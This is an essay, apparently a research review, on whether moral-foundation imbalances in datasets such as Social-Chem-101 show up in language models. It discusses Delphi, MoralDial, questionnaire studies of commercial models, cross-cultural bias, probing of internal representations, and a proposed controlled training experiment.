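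Prediction requires care about which groups to compare. Jensen, in *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism* (1998), interviewed 80 adults in India and the United States. In both countries, religious progressives reasoned more in terms of autonomy and the orthodox more in terms of divinity. When asked about suicide in terminal illness, orthodox participants in both countries said that God should decide when a life ends, while progressives talked about pain. The label "Indians think she should go" would therefore misdescribe many Indians. If the two groups in the table each made up half of one country, the national average of 45% would not describe either group.

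Existing datasets contain parts of this scheme. Annotators for Social-Chem-101 recorded which foundations a rule of thumb involves separately from how many people would agree with it, although they didn't record which people. The problem is that the rules aren't attributed to anyone, so a model that learns to write sentences like "Daughters should put their family first" learns to assert them. It could give the same information without taking a side by writing "Her parents would probably say that daughters should put their family first."

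Labeling a moral concern doesn't mean approving of it. A dataset can therefore cover loyalty, authority and sanctity without endorsing ugly appeals to them, such as appeals to racial purity, which are sanctity concerns. A model has to recognize these appeals in order to object to them.

The political argument does not establish how many loyalty or sanctity items a dataset needs. A few hundred varied and accurate ones might be enough for a model to recognize these concerns, even if the dataset had ten times as many care items.

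### Whose norms the labels record

The strongest worry about including more binding norms is that a dataset recording "the" norm of a community may record what its most powerful members want from everyone else. The rule about fish restricts widows, and under the family's plan the daughter loses her job while her brother keeps his. In *The Culture of Morality* (2002), Turiel points out that people with less power in a society, such as women and minorities, often oppose its arrangements. *Moral lives across cultures* likewise describes people who disagree with their culture's norms, resist them and sometimes change them.

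Low-caste residents of Bhubaneswar also regarded the local rules as moral obligations, and poorer Brazilians condemned the harmless offenses more than students did, so binding norms are not simply the opinions of an elite. But the stories about flags and chickens did not involve rules that keep poor people poor. And someone who has grown up with few alternatives may sincerely endorse a rule that is against her interests.

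Even if some duties of loyalty and authority are genuine, powerful people can misuse appeals to them, so data collectors should ask daughters and widows as well as fathers. They should also record any disagreement in the labels instead of settling it by majority vote.

Leaving these norms out would not protect the daughter either. If she asks a model to help her write to her parents, it needs to take account of both what they will hold against her and her own side. She might say that nobody should have to give up their job because their family has decided they should. Without a liberty category, an annotator might well label that rule as authority, the same label given to the duty she is refusing.

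## Whether the imbalance reaches the models

Moral datasets are at most a small part of what a modern language model learns from. The 292,000 rules in Social-Chem-101 come to about three million words at ten words each, while developers train large models on trillions. The best evidence that an unbalanced dataset makes an unbalanced model therefore comes from two older systems, whose developers trained them directly on moral datasets and published which ones.

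### Delphi and MoralDial

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021. Delphi was a language model trained on the 1.7 million moral judgments in the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines Social-Chem-101 with four other crowdsourced datasets. Users typed in a situation, and Delphi returned a short comment and a verdict of good, bad or discretionary.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, adapted the MFQ for Delphi. Delphi couldn't answer on a scale, so they turned each item into several statements and counted the verdicts. At first this worked poorly for the second half of the questionnaire, because Delphi agreed with every statement and disagreed with almost every direct negation, so they added milder objections. For example, one of the loyalty points depended on Delphi disagreeing with "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history."

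Delphi scored highest on care and fairness, followed by authority, sanctity and loyalty. On a second questionnaire, based on Shweder's three ethics, it scored highest on autonomy. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's output resembles the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kind of people who provided most of the labels. They had no data on the annotators' politics and relied on general studies of Mechanical Turk workers.

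The ranking is what one would expect if the imbalance carried over, but the wording may partly explain the low loyalty score, since a patriot can admit to being ashamed of some episode in their country's history. Fraser and colleagues also had no version of the same model without the moral training, so the model could have had this lean before that training.

Delphi's verdicts on specific cases did not fit the ranking either. It rated all five of Haidt's harmless offenses as wrong, including eating the family dog, although educated, liberal Americans mostly tolerate them. It also rated 11 of 16 acts that were merely odd as wrong, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Delphi may simply have rated anything unusual as wrong. If so, its answers about the dog are little evidence of how it treats sanctity.

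In *MoralDial*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a small chatbot, Blenderbot, to discuss moral questions. They used rules from Social-Chem-101 and about 384,000 samples of dialogue, mostly built from the Moral Integrity Corpus. Care was the most common foundation in the training answers, at 36.9%.

To find out whether the chatbot leaned the same way, they chose 1,659 test questions to which the corpus has answers based on different foundations, 3,553 answers in all. For each foundation, they calculated

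ratio = chatbot answers based on the foundation / corpus answers based on the foundation

The chatbot answered each question once. If it had matched the corpus's mix of foundations, every foundation's ratio would have been about 1,659 / 3,553, or 0.47. Instead, care had the highest ratio, so it made up a larger share of the chatbot's mix than of the corpus's mix for the same questions.

A model can exaggerate an imbalance if it always gives its most probable answer. Suppose that 40% of the training answers to some type of question appeal to care, 30% to fairness and 30% to loyalty. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly but always picks the most likely option will appeal to care every time. Sun and colleagues generated text with beam search, which favors probable answers.

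They only "speculate" that the chatbot's lean toward care comes from their data. They analyzed the trained chatbot but not the original Blenderbot, which may already have favored care. They also used a classifier trained on the same corpus to label the foundation behind each answer, and its errors may have favored the most common label.

### Tests of commercial models

Researchers have since given questionnaires and scenarios to general-purpose models, whose training data are mostly secret. Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Ethics Benchmark*, compared five models' answers to the MFQ with average human answers. Each foundation's score is

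score = 100 × (1 − average distance from the human answer / 5)

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Drop from care to sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 95.2 | 93.7 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 9.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.1 | 94.3 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.5 | 91.4 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 13.2 |
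| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 86.7 | 84.2 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 18.2 |

All five models do worse on the binding foundations, but so does the human baseline, probably because people disagree more about sanctity than about care. The human drop is 9.1 points, which accounts for most of Claude's 11.2-point drop but only half of Llama's 18.2-point drop.

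These scores measure how close a model's answers are to human answers, not how much weight the model gives to a moral foundation. If people rate an item 2 out of 5 on average, a model that answers 1 and a model that answers 3 both score 80. A low sanctity score could therefore come from a model that rates sanctity higher than people do.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* avoids this problem by reporting the direction of each difference. Its author, Peter Kirgis, had 21 models rate how wrong the acts in the Moral Foundations Vignettes were and compared the ratings with those of a representative American sample. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the human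 ones.

The biggest gap was for loyalty, and OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings. If models copied the proportions of moral datasets, the biggest gap would probably be for sanctity, the rarest foundation in the labelled Twitter and Reddit corpora. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train models to show. A model trained to favor honesty might rate the employee's joke to competitors about his company's bad year as only slightly wrong, even if it had learned from many loyalty rules.

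The study can't show which stage of training produced the differences. Models from the same company had similar profiles, which Kirgis considers consistent with an effect of fine-tuning (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). But those models may also share much of their original training text.

### The reasons models give in advice

People rarely ask chatbots to rate things on a scale. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They rewrote 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole to remove the forum's style, then had ten models judge each one and give reasons. They sorted the values in the models' reasons and in 51,776 human judgments into 60 categories.

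The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the mentions in the models' reasons, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common values in human reasons. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of human mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |

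Loyalty, authority and sanctity are not in the top ten for either the people or the models. The people were commenting on the forum that supplies much of the material for Scruples and Social-Chem-101, so their reasons show roughly what a model could learn from it. The models' reasons were much more concentrated, so copying the forum's proportions can't be the whole explanation. The models may have exaggerated the most common values, as MoralDial's chatbot seems to have done, or the companies' fine-tuning may have narrowed their answers.

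Part of the contrast comes from comparing a crowd with a few models. A post had replies from 42 people on average, and one person who answered it 42 times would also repeat themselves. However, when Russo and colleagues prompted the models to use values that people raise on the topic, the models' answers became 13.1% more diverse. The models could therefore produce some of the missing reasons but seldom did so without such prompts.

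### Estimates of moral values in other countries

A model can also predict what other people value, whatever its own answers would be. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Aliah Zewail, Mohammad Atari and two colleagues asked several GPT models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the MFQ-2. They then compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people.

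*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models generally overestimated moral concern in Western countries, such as Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones, such as Nigeria and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models still underestimated moral concern in non-Western populations when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries and prompted the models in the local languages.

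The results by foundation only partly match the imbalance in the datasets. The models underestimated sanctity in most countries and overestimated care in Western ones. But they overestimated authority in Western countries and underestimated equality, which is part of fairness, in most of the world. A simple preference for care and fairness over the binding foundations would not produce this pattern.

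Atari told Dolan that the models may be more accurate for countries with more press freedom. This suggests that the differences in accuracy come from the general text that models learn from, because press freedom affects how much a country's people publish about themselves but has no obvious effect on moral datasets that American crowdworkers wrote. Atari suspects that cultural bias in the data and the fine-tuning that makes chatbots acceptable to users both contribute to the models' errors.

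In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had six open-weight models answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries or cultural groups, 50 times for each. In the human data, countries differed most on authority, loyalty and sanctity, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, showed little difference between countries on authority and loyalty. A model like this could have a reasonable average for loyalty and still give Egypt and Japan nearly the same score.

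But the models varied a lot. The country made a statistically significant difference on 2 of 36 questions for Mistral 7B and on 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Larger models also weren't always closer to the human answers. The larger Mistral model was much closer than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model was further away.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found a similar flattening when it compared models with two international opinion surveys. The models rated most topics as more acceptable than people did and underestimated how much countries disagree, especially about sexuality and family norms. Many of those disagreements involve sanctity or duties to parents, so the flattening affects judgments about the binding foundations more than it would affect judgments about a topic like theft.

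### What a questionnaire score means for a model

Most of these studies assume that a questionnaire measures something stable in a model. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 17 models, using the MFQ and two questionnaires on sexism and racism.

Rephrasing the questions changed the answers about as much as it does for people. Reversing the order of the answer options, so that a scale began with "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree", changed the answers much more. In the worst case, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

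A model's tendency to choose the first option could distort the level of its MFQ scores more than the ranking of the foundations. The model will score high on all five foundations with one order of options and low on all five with the other. The gap between care and loyalty will shrink but won't necessarily reverse. Researchers can check for this by asking every question with the options in both orders and averaging the answers.

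Jung and colleagues then compared the models' scores with the advice they gave on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to someone in authority. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the advice favored the relevant foundation. If the MFQ worked as intended, a model with a high authority score would more often advise people to defer. But for all three questionnaires, the correlations between test scores and behavior were negative or weakly positive. The models that scored lowest on racism tended to show more racial bias when they recommended neighborhoods to live in.

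Researchers should therefore be wary of using the MFQ to predict which of two models will give more traditional advice. But the comparison covered only 16 models, because one could not follow the instructions for giving advice. With so few models, a measured correlation typically differs from the true one by about 1/√15, or 0.26, so a real but moderate link could easily look weak.

A weak correlation across models is also compatible with a lean that they all share. Suppose every model scores between 4.0 and 4.2 on care and between 2.9 and 3.1 on loyalty, and all of them favor care in their advice. If the small differences between models were noise, the correlation would be close to zero, even though the MFQ had correctly shown that the models favor care. Jung and colleagues' results cast more doubt on rankings of models than on Kirgis's finding about the average model, which comes from concrete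 cases rather than the MFQ.

Models' scores also vary with the language of the prompt. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models the MFQ in six languages. Care scored fairly high in most of them, but the other foundations varied, and sanctity was unusually prominent in Hindi. A model's score in English may therefore reflect how it responds to English rather than a general moral leaning. Because the same models were tested in every language and the best-known moral datasets are in English, the variation also suggests that general training text matters.

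### Moral foundations before fine-tuning

Looking inside a model avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. As a model reads text, it represents it as long lists of numbers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used these lists to look for each foundation in 14 open-weight models. Seven were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and the other seven were their fine-tuned versions.

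1. They fed each model about 200 short scenarios per foundation, such as violations of loyalty, and averaged the resulting numbers.
2. They subtracted the average for other scenarios. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that stands for loyalty.
3. They fed the model comments from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus and checked whether comments with a loyalty label lay further along that direction than others.

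Yu and colleagues detected all five foundations in all seven base models. Authority was the easiest to detect and loyalty the hardest, so the binding foundations were not consistently weaker. The separation was sometimes slight, though. They report AUC values above 0.55 in every case, where guessing would give 0.5.

Fine-tuning then made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B, sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, and all five foundations less distinct in Qwen 2.5 7B. If fine-tuning always favored care and fairness, the changes should look more alike.

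However, a foundation can be easy to detect in a model but have little influence on its judgments. To test for influence, Yu and colleagues added each direction to the model's internal numbers while it answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount they added. The directions therefore affect answers, at least on a questionnaire. In four of the models, Yu and colleagues also added only the ten narrower features that best matched each direction. For care, these included separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 combinations, the narrower features moved the score more strongly than the whole direction did.

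Results from older models are another reason to doubt that general text alone produces the lean toward care and fairness. *AI Psychometrics* gave the MFQ to several older models, which put more emphasis on loyalty, authority and sanctity than politically moderate Americans do. Jung and colleagues describe these models as similar to BERT, which predates today's chatbots and the fine-tuning that shapes them. If those scores are valid, later changes in training may have reversed that emphasis. But the scores come from the kind of questionnaire that Jung and colleagues found unreliable.

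### Why the cause is still unknown

Commercial models differ from one another in at least three ways at once:

- **Pretraining text**, the huge collection of writing from which a model first learns to predict words.
- **Preference tuning**, in which people or other models compare replies and the developer trains the model toward the preferred ones.
- **Company policy**, such as rules about honesty or offensive content, which affects what the developer rewards.

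Moral datasets could enter at the first or second stage, or not at all. Outsiders can't check, because the companies don't publish full lists of their training data. The Value Imprint audit doesn't settle the question for preference tuning, because preferred and rejected conversations in Anthropic's public data had almost the same mix of values.

A shared source could also give datasets and models the same imbalance without either influencing the other. Russo and colleagues point out that developers train language models extensively on Reddit, which also supplies much of the material for Scruples and Social-Chem-101. If Reddit users mostly discuss care and fairness, a model could learn the same emphasis directly from their posts, even if developers removed every moral dataset from its training.

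Even Delphi, whose moral training data are known, changed after its release. An early version answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and version 1.04 answered "It's acceptable". Anyone who tested only one version and attributed its answer to the annotators could have been wrong.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

The most direct test would be to train copies of the same model on versions of a moral dataset that differ only in the share of examples about each moral foundation. Sun and colleagues came close to proposing this when they wrote that changing the data could be a way to shape a model's moral foundations.

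Social-Chem-101 is large enough to supply the material. Each version could have 20,000 rules of thumb:

| Version | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and sanctity |
|---|---|---|
| Usual imbalance | 80% | 20% |
| Equal foundations | 40% | 60% |
| Reversed imbalance | 20% | 80% |
| Control | 20,000 sentences with no moral content | |

The reversed version would need about 5,300 sanctity rules. If sanctity is about as common in Social-Chem-101 as in daily events, the dataset should contain roughly 15,000. Several annotators would first have to confirm the labels, because most rules had only one annotator. The researchers would also have to match the versions for source, length, severity and the share of rules that condemn rather than permit. Otherwise, a version with more sanctity rules might also contain more disgusting behavior or more posts from r/confessions.

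The main result would be how much of a change in the data shows up in the model's advice:

carryover = change in the binding share of the model's reasons / change in the binding share of its training rules

If raising the binding share of the rules from 20% to 60% raises the binding share of the model's reasons from 15% to 27%, the carryover is 12 / 40, or 0.3. A carryover of 0 would mean that the mix of foundations in the rules makes no difference to the model's reasons, and a value above 1 would mean that the binding share changes more in the reasons than in the rules.

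Training the same model twice on the same data gives slightly different results, so each version would need several runs. If the binding share of the model's reasons has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, five runs per version would give a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points, for the difference between two versions. A 12-point difference would be unmistakable, and a 4-point one would still be fairly clear.

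Jung and colleagues' results are a good reason not to measure the outcome with the MFQ. The models could instead give advice on new dilemmas, and raters who don't know which version produced each reply could record the concerns it mentions and the action it recommends. These should be separate measures, because a model might learn to mention loyalty more often without recommending loyal actions more often. In half of the runs, the rules could be attributed to someone ("Her parents would say that...") to test whether a model can learn about a norm without adopting it.

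The researchers would then give every copy the same preference tuning and test it again. If the copies differed before the tuning but not after it, moral datasets could shape a model and still explain little about finished chatbots. The researchers could also test Kirgis's explanation for the low loyalty ratings by repeating the tuning under two company policies, one of which emphasizes honesty more.

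A positive result would show that moral datasets *can* produce the lean, but not that they did so in GPT-4o or Claude, because training a small model on twenty thousand rules at the end is a much stronger intervention than scattering the same rules among trillions of words. A clear negative result would be more informative about commercial models, because if the stronger intervention had no effect, the weaker one would be unlikely to have much.
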